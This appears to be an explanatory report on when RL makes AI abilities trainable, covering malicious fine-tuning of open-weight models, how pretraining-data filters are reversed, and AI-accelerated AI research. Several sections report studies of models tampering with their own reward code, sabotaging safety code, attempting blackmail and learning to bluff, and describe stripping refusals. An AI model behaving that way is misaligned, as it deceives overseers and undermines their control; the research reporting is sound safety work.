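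Older forecasts based on size alone would have failed for similar reasons. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which models with 137 billion and 175 billion parameters scored close to chance, while a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better. They suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this. They also point to InstructGPT, in which fine-tuning and human feedback let a 1.3-billion-parameter model beat much larger ones in human ratings.

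Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. The second version gained abilities at a higher loss than the first, measured on the same held-out text. Forecasts of ability based on loss must therefore be refitted when the training data change.

Predictions that assume today's recipes will tend to be too late, because new recipes can lower the known requirement for a given task and budget but can't raise it. Applying a requirement from a simple task to a harder one can make the predicted date too early. For example, an RL recipe that works from 35 successful groups in a text puzzle may need far more on a task where successes are less informative.

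Predicting which future model can be trained to critique itself requires forecasting how well it will judge its own outputs. This is hard to extrapolate because the relative generation-verification gap did not grow with compute in every model family.

A better training recipe can also lower the requirement below the level of an existing model, as happened with the Manufactoria puzzles. If that model's weights are public, the ability can become trainable as soon as someone publishes the recipe, and a forecaster who watches only for new models will miss it.

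## When harmful skills and habits become trainable

Training can make a model harmful deliberately, when someone teaches it a dangerous skill such as breaking into computer networks, or accidentally, when ordinary training reinforces a bad habit such as cheating on tests. RL can strengthen a skill or habit only if the model sometimes shows it and is rewarded when it does. An attacker therefore has to get the model above the threshold for the dangerous skill, while a developer who wants to prevent a bad habit has to keep the model below the threshold for that habit.

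### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

Developers usually test the version of a model they plan to release. If they publish its weights (its parameters), anyone can train it further, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats ordinary tests as a lower bound on what the model might do in the worst case.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous further training could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good RL software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to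 almost zero while preserving its general ability. They then used RL to make one version as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

The researchers compared the results with three other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of dangerous capability. The biology version improved substantially, mainly because it stopped refusing and could use the browser. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. The cybersecurity version hardly improved. Its gain on the hardest challenges was within the margin of error. Every model scored zero without hints in simulated networks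 that required a series of steps. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached High.

In biology, the improvement came mainly from ending refusals and from browsing. Neither could add much in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused those tasks and browsing seldom helped with them. Most of the failures were general, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach. The model had already had extensive RL on general skills of this kind, and a few hundred more exercises added little.

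Despite the cybersecurity result, RL might be able to teach the model to solve the hardest challenges. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated a curve to estimate that the model would solve 75% of them given 367 attempts at each, so it probably had rare successes on many of them. The researchers kept these challenges for testing and trained only on easier ones, but an attacker with many hard challenges could reinforce the rare successes directly. The researchers acknowledge that their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and further pre-training might have achieved more than RL.

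The closest tests from 2026 are narrower. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, for security professionals. According to the company's figures in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), it answered 95% of requests about advanced cybersecurity work, compared with 1.5% for Sol. But Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both versions High, one level below Critical. The Next Web reports that the specialised version did worse than Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them, which OpenAI attributed to shorter write-ups. The training thus changed the model's willingness to answer far more than its measured ability.

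SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests of a variant of OpenAI's flagship model without its biological safeguards. Refusals therefore didn't affect the results, but nobody had trained the variant to be better at biology, so the tests provide little evidence of what such training could add.

A worst-case test also becomes outdated quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. In 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in a new model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation that put the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on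 cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous tasks that the evaluators set.

### Why skills with automatic checks come first

Cyber threats have arrived sooner than other kinds partly because AI development rewards skills that are easy to validate, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the American think tank CSIS. The time it takes to check an attempt explains much of this. The example run in earlier sections includes 153,600 attempts. If a program can check each one in ten seconds, 100 machines can check them all in just over four hours. If each check instead requires a week-long laboratory experiment, the run would take about 29 years, even with 100 experiments at a time.

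Cybersecurity also has a large supply of ready-made problems. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes RL in which a model must reproduce known bugs in real software, drawn from a public collection of tens of thousands of confirmed cases. The check still had to be designed carefully, because complex programs can crash for many reasons and rewarding any crash would teach the model to find the easiest one instead of the bug in question. The developers decided against using a language model as the judge because its verdicts on the same attempt varied. In *Trident* (2026), a small model attacked simulated networks protected by trained defenders. It only partly overcame them with good prompts alone, but RL with verifiable rewards gave it a decisive advantage.

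Human judges are cheaper than a laboratory but much slower than a program, and they disagree with each other. Developers can instead train on questions with an answer key, which makes RL possible in biology but rewards knowledge about experiments, not the ability to carry them out. These limits slow progress on laboratory skills but don't prevent it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2025 study in which novices attempted laboratory work with help from language models. The models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on experience was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave better advice, which suggests that general progress can improve skills that no program can check.

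### Removing what training would build on

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot prevent others from training it, but can try to remove the knowledge that further training would build on. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to exclude text on dual-use biology, which could serve both medicine and weapons. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. The resulting models did as well as models trained on unfiltered data on unrelated subjects, but much worse on questions used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

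The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred. But filtering did not help when the prompt contained the information, because a filtered model could read a passage and answer questions about it. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes harmful text, reduced this problem. No combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and relevant text in the prompt at the same time.

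Filtering single tokens out of training data can remove more of a subject than filtering whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Restoring its medical performance by fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading method that removes knowledge after pre-training.

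Even so, the cost to an attacker can be small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing, provided that the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. They also trained models of protein sequences without any viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model. This matters for release decisions because, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

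Partial filtering may achieve even less. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological data in gpt-oss's pre-training, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without this reduction.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question what makes filtered models resistant to tampering. A transformer's attention to earlier tokens depends on the products of two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If an attacker multiplies every query by 8 and divides every key by 8, the products and the model's answers stay the same, but each training step now changes the model differently. The researchers applied this change to the *Deep Ignorance* models and fine-tuned them on biology questions for 293 steps. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy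 on the training questions without the change and 69.3% with it, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. On questions left out of the fine-tuning, the modified filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one (54% versus 60%), though with three runs of each model that difference is uncertain too. The result shows that a measured number of training steps can badly overstate the work a determined attacker needs to do.

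All of these attacks used text or worked answers rather than RL. Filtering probably protects better against RL, since a model that knows almost nothing about a subject will rarely succeed at tasks in that subject. But an attacker who has the removed text can fine-tune the model on it first and then use RL. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers can use the removed text during pre-training to make the subject harder for the model to learn later.

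### How one bad habit makes another trainable

Bad habits can develop without an attacker, whenever training also rewards a shortcut. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) showed that mild habits can prepare a model for worse ones. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, from flattery to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model that had not gone through the series never did in 100,000 trials.

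The researchers did not go on to reward this tampering, but the formula for useful groups can be used to estimate how often RL would have had an example to reinforce. At a rate of 45 in 32,768, about 209 groups in a run of 9,600 groups of 16 attempts would include tampering. The other model's 100,000 attempts without tampering suggest no more than about five such groups. Training on minor dishonesty could therefore make tampering easy for RL to reinforce, when RL would otherwise probably never have found it.

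Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied cheating on real programming tasks from the company's own training. The researchers first told a model about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. This gave RL the early examples it needed, and the model learned to pass tests without solving the problems. It also began to misbehave in other situations, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research. Telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this other misbehavior, although the model still cheated. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), teaching a model through synthetic documents does not provide this protection.

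Developers cannot always prevent a habit by deleting examples of it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied habits that models pick up when fine-tuned on another model's responses. One was a tendency to attempt blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the responses with those of a different model removed the habit, but dropping the same prompts did not. Other responses apparently also passed on the habit, without showing it in a way a filter could detect.

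### When bluffing pays better than trying

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when RL will teach a model to bluff. In one of its tasks, a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. No test can prove that a program is correct, so training rewards the answer "correct" without checking it. A model that bluffs by calling a buggy program correct is therefore always rewarded.

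Let $b$ be the reward for the unchecked answer, $r$ the reward for a confirmed bug, and $p$ the probability that the model's attempt to demonstrate a bug succeeds. On a buggy program, the bluff earns $b$ and an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. RL should therefore favour honest attempts if

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a confirmed bug and 0.7 for calling the program correct, an answer that isn't checked. A model that finds bugs in 80% of its attempts will learn to look for them, while one that succeeds in 60% will learn to call buggy programs correct. The same reward can therefore make a stronger model honest and a weaker one dishonest. This is a competition threshold, as described in the section on why RL stalls.

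The researchers tested the rule on small models in seven settings. Four used logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from given facts, and two used programs. In the seventh, models answered grade-school mathematics problems and received the sure reward for saying "I don't know". A run counted as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest kind of answer at most 20% of the time, and as surviving if it did so at least 60% of the time. The table shows values of $pr/b$ at which every run collapsed or every run survived, using those closest to the threshold. Most entries are based on one or two runs.

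| Setting | $p$ before RL | Every run collapsed | Every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Easier puzzles, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Harder logic puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Harder puzzles, after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.71 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
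| Mathematics with "I don't know" | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs that started slightly below 1 survived because the model got better at honest attempts during training. On the easier puzzles at a starting ratio of 0.95, for example, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio above 1 before the honest attempts disappeared. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that initially rewarded honest attempts as well as the checker did, but did not reward improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived, while all nine with the lottery collapsed.

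The simple rule leaves out the programs that really are correct. Training on them rewards the answer "correct", and this carries over to the buggy ones. The full condition is

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate on problems where the model still gives both answers, and $\kappa$ measures the pull from the correct programs. This pull is strong at first and fades as the model learns to recognise correct programs. Runs just above the threshold therefore become less honest before they recover. In the programming runs at a ratio of 1.25, honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended, so someone who stopped such a run early would wrongly conclude that honesty does not recover.

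Rewarding honest attempts much more heavily also taught the two programming models to report bugs that were not there. At a reward ratio of 3, they classified only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, compared with 80% and 74% before RL.

A safer approach is to raise the model's competence first. On the harder puzzles, three models trained from the start at a ratio of 0.92 fell to 4–15% honesty and ended at 20–47%. When the model was first trained with a reward given only for valid proofs and then trained at the same 0.92 ratio, honesty stayed above two-thirds in all three runs. Where both answers can be proved, as in these puzzles, developers can keep the stricter reward, under which the models were at least 90% honest throughout.

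The models that collapsed could still tell the two cases apart. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of the models trained on the easier puzzles ranked a true case above a false one 92–99% of the time, so RL had changed these models' reports more than their ability to recognise the difference.

All the models in these experiments succeeded in most of their honest attempts before RL began. On a task where only 5% of honest attempts succeed, a success would have to earn more than 20 times the reward of a bluff for RL to favor honesty, and rewards that large might cause the false alarms seen in the programming runs. RL is therefore most likely to favor bluffing on the hardest problems, where people are also least able to check the answers.

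### Testing by training

A model that fails a test of dangerous skills today may pass it after one more training run. On the Manufactoria puzzles, training took a model from no successes in 12,800 attempts to solving nearly all of them. A useful safety test for an open-weight model therefore includes an attempt to train the skill, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls such tests a necessary step before release. Scale AI has developed BioRiskEval, which tests open biological models partly by fine-tuning them to recover harmful capabilities.

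If a model fails the test and a capable team then fails to train the skill, that should count as strong evidence of safety, even though someone can always propose another training run. It was strong evidence for gpt-oss because OpenAI used its best RL methods and more computing than most attackers could afford, and it knew the model better than any outsider. An attacker with fewer resources and the same general approach would probably have done no better.

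The developer's test is weaker evidence about attackers who use different methods. An attacker might have harder practice problems, give the model hints during training, or combine fine-tuning with documents in the prompt, as in the attack that defeated every safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*. If the weights are public, attackers can also use methods invented after the test.

A few failed runs could also be due to chance. If each run has the same probability of taking off, a single failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above 95%. Three failures rule out probabilities above 63%, and ten rule out those above 26%. A developer can learn more from each failed run by recording how often the model succeeded during training, because a run that had a few hundred successes but did not take off failed differently from a run that had none.

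A failed attempt to train a dangerous skill provides almost no evidence about unintended habits. An attacker rewards the skill itself, while a habit such as bluffing depends on flaws in the rewards the developer uses every day. To test for habits, a developer has to run the ordinary training, or a smaller version of it, and look for answers that earned reward even though the model didn't do the work. Reward may rise throughout such a run even if the model is bluffing, so the developer has to include cases where it already knows the right answer.

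## When AI systems could train better AI systems

People still run the training methods described so far. They choose the task, write the reward, decide how much compute to use and work out why a run has failed. AI systems that did this work well could help build better ones, which would do it better still. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this loop has its own threshold, below which it produces little improvement and above which it becomes self-sustaining.

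The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, asked how much further an AI would improve if it used each gain to improve itself again. He thought the returns could stay high, partly because humans evolved from ape-like ancestors without needing enormously larger brains.

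Combined with the idea of a threshold, this becomes an argument for a sudden start:

1. AI research needs several abilities at once, such as choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code and interpreting the result.
2. A system that lacks any of these abilities contributes little, so the loop yields little until all of them are present.
3. Once they are present, each improvement helps to produce the next.
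4. Progress may therefore jump with little warning.

The first two steps are plausible if the system gets no help, because one unreliable ability can make a whole project fail, just as one unreliable step can make a long task fail.

### The arithmetic of feedback

Suppose that an improvement of size 1 makes possible a further improvement of size $r$, which makes possible another of size $r^2$, and so on. If $r$ is below 1, the total is

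$$1+r+r^2+r^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips. The same sum describes a nuclear chain reaction, where $r$ is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The table shows the total after different numbers of rounds, counting the original improvement as the first round.

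| $r$ | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | 2,610 | no limit |

Whether $r$ is above or below 1 makes an enormous difference in the end but very little at first. If each round took three months, a loop with $r = 0.95$ and one with $r = 1.05$ would still look fairly similar after two and a half years. A sudden start requires either that $r$ rise well above 1 in a short time or that the rounds be very short.

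The length of a round can itself change. Suppose that each generation of AI makes research $s$ times faster, while each new generation is $h$ times harder to build than the last. If the first generation takes time $T_0$, generation $n$ after it takes

$$T_n=T_0\left(\frac{h}{s}\right)^n$$

If $T_0$ is 12 months, research speed doubles with each generation and difficulty stays constant, the generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of them would fit into 24 months. If each generation is 1.5 times harder than the last, any number would fit into 48 months. If each is twice as hard, every generation takes 12 months. The third premise can therefore be true, with every generation helping to build the next, even if progress doesn't accelerate.

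### Whether a worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to the sudden-start argument. He argued that before anyone has an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will probably have one that is slightly worse at it, and before that a mediocre one. People would use these earlier systems, so research would already have accelerated when the excellent one arrived. Christiano expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this "slow" version would be much faster than any economic growth in history.

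The objection is mainly to the second premise. A person can supply whatever ability a system lacks, so a system that can write code but can't choose a research question is still useful. If AI does a share $a$ of the work in negligible time and people do the rest at their usual pace, research becomes $1/(1-a)$ times as fast, which is 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. A laboratory has to pass through the smaller speed-ups on the way to full automation, though full automation can look like a jump because most of the speed-up comes from the last few per cent.

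Trainability thresholds complicate Christiano's reply, because AI sometimes gains a *skill* without first having a worse version of it. On the Manufactoria puzzles, a better reward took the same base model from no measured successes to nearly complete mastery in one training run. The effect of such a jump depends on what else AI can already do. Suppose the new skill accounts for 20% of research work. If people were doing everything before, research becomes 1.25 times as fast. If AI was already doing 79% of the work, the speed-up over research without AI rises from about 5 times to 100 times. An abrupt training success is therefore most dangerous when it gives AI the last ability that people were still contributing.

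One early experiment with a loop of this kind got different results from stronger and weaker models. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues wrote a short program that prompts a language model for improved versions of some code and keeps the best one. They then ran it on its own code and scored each new version by how well it improved solutions to other problems. With GPT-4, the average score rose over successive rounds. Its proposals included known search methods such as genetic algorithms, and the improved program also worked better on tasks it had not been tuned for. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average score fell, and only about one run in eight gained at least 3%.

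This looks like a threshold, though as with many of the others, success below it was less likely rather than impossible. But the loop improved only the program around GPT-4 and not the model itself, which limited how far the gains could go. Loops that do retrain the model on its own judgements have tended to stop improving it within a few rounds, as described in the section on self-critique.

### How compute limits the loop

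AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and thinking faster doesn't give them more of it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double if compute kept growing at the same rate.

Her calculation treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. If better algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of past growth, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. She then assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on labour $L$ and experimental compute $K$:

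$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress}\propto\sqrt{L\,K}$$

With $K$ on its old path, tripling this rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra is uncertain about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it, so she gives a range of four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster, so she estimates that sustaining a doubling takes roughly ten times as much. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, although people often misjudge their own productivity.

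The square root means that limited compute slows progress, but enough extra labour can always compensate. The real limit could be much stricter. If 30% of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast researchers would speed the project up only about 3.3 times. The calculation does not show which description is better, and the difference matters more as AI does more of the thinking.

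Compute also limits how well RL can teach research skills directly. Testing an attempt to speed up a piece of code might take one GPU-hour. The example run from earlier sections, with 153,600 attempts, would then need about 154,000 GPU-hours, roughly one and a half times as much as Khatri and colleagues' longest ScaleRL run. If judging a research idea takes a small training experiment of 1,000 GPU-hours, the same number of attempts would need about 154 million GPU-hours. Developers could use much smaller experiments instead, but the reward would then favour ideas that work at small scale.

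### What models can do in AI research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

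Models did much worse where the work depended on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect this pattern if RL is driving much of the progress, since no program can quickly check whether a research direction is well chosen. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found faster progress on three measures that all centre on programming and mathematics.

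So the abilities needed for AI research are not arriving together. That weakens the case for a sudden start today, because AI systems already help somewhat to build better ones while people supply the missing judgement. But judgement may be the last ability to arrive, and it would then have its largest effect, because the work still left to people limits the speed of the whole process. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

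If the 3.6-month doubling continued, a horizon of 27 hours would become a working month, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months. Several findings make that date uncertain:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.
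- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, this would shift the date by about four months. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
- Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

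Naam's objection is the most serious. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Real research often lacks the clear instructions and definite end that benchmark tasks have.

Even the benchmark figure has been hard to forecast. In January 2026, Cotra's middle estimate for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already looked much too low, because METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the new Claude Opus 4.6. But the uncertainty range on METR's estimate was 5 to 66 hours, and November's figure of 27 hours, based on different tasks, is close to her original forecast.

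### Evidence from inside Anthropic

A time horizon measures what a model can do on a test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is making AI research faster. To produce it, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data.

Its main public measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because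 its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative judgement that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

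The feedback formula gives a rough estimate of $r$ from these figures. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the rate would have been 1.2 times the old one without AI's help. Going from 1.2 to 2 takes an $r$ of 0.4. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 corresponds to values of $r$ between about 0.07 and 0.52. On this reading, AI is speeding up its own development, but the feedback is well below the point at which it would sustain itself.

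That is only a snapshot, though. The calculation assumes that each gain has already had its full effect, and $r$ may rise as models improve. A better coding model also keeps helping for as long as people use it, so the version of the arithmetic with shrinking generations may be closer to the truth. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. (Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the use of AI models to build better ones. In its full form, people play no part.)

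One year of faster progress isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, though it can count against the second premise of the sudden-start argument, because AI appears to have contributed a great deal while people still directed the research. If the estimate is right, Christiano's mediocre self-improver already exists. How soon an excellent one follows depends on how fast the remaining human work shrinks and how quickly the research gets harder.

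### What counts as a threshold for AI companies

Companies' safety policies have to set rules despite this uncertainty. The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 sets a threshold that is met when the company observes *or expects* its models improving at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. According to Cotra, AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

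OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 focused more on the individual model. A model reached the High level if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 had one level for models that can substantially accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, and another for models that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a cost similar to the team's.

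None of these definitions covers what a model could be *trained* to do. Suppose a model writes excellent code but chooses poor experiments, and one RL run on records of past projects would correct this. The model could remain below OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's full-automation levels until somebody did the run. Anthropic's rule might count it sooner, but only if the company expected the run to work. Google DeepMind partly addressed this in its first framework, in 2024, by planning new tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, as well as after every sixfold increase in effective compute. Trying to train the ability, as OpenAI did for dangerous skills in gpt-oss, would test for this more directly.

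In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI's effect on its research was "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

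Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that, according to a document from the day before, the company's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it. Both can be true, because the document was about a single model and the statement to investors was about where the company's research is heading.

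A rule based only on observed progress would react late. If the rate of progress doubled overnight, the average over the past twelve months would be only 1.5 times the old rate after six months, and would take a full year to double. Including expected progress in the rule avoids this delay, but then the rule depends on forecasts by a company that may not want to slow down. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) likens waiting until a model is close to a dangerous level to braking only near the edge of a cliff. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected.

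### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the loop in which AI is used to improve AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that this use ranges from routine work, such as writing code to filter data, to models building their own successors without human involvement or understanding. AI cannot yet build its successors this way, but he thinks it may be able to soon and that no company should allow it.

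Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly better model can help improve future models. A government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on improving AI capabilities. The company has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready.

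Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reactor by absorbing neutrons. The comparison is only partly right, because a control rod lowers $r$, whereas a wait lengthens each round and leaves the gain per round about the same. A wait therefore has the largest effect when rounds are short. A fourteen-day wait would hardly matter if each round took a year, but it would halve the pace if each round took two weeks and research stopped during the wait.

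But research does not stop, because researchers can continue with the previous model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect with a model of how AI research might accelerate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
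|---|---|---|
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay to pre-training has a much smaller effect, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They estimated a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. Many new models would appear on the way, but each delay is only two or three times as long as a single wait because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the one being held back. Neither delay is close to the extra year or two that Amodei had written could greatly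 reduce the risk.

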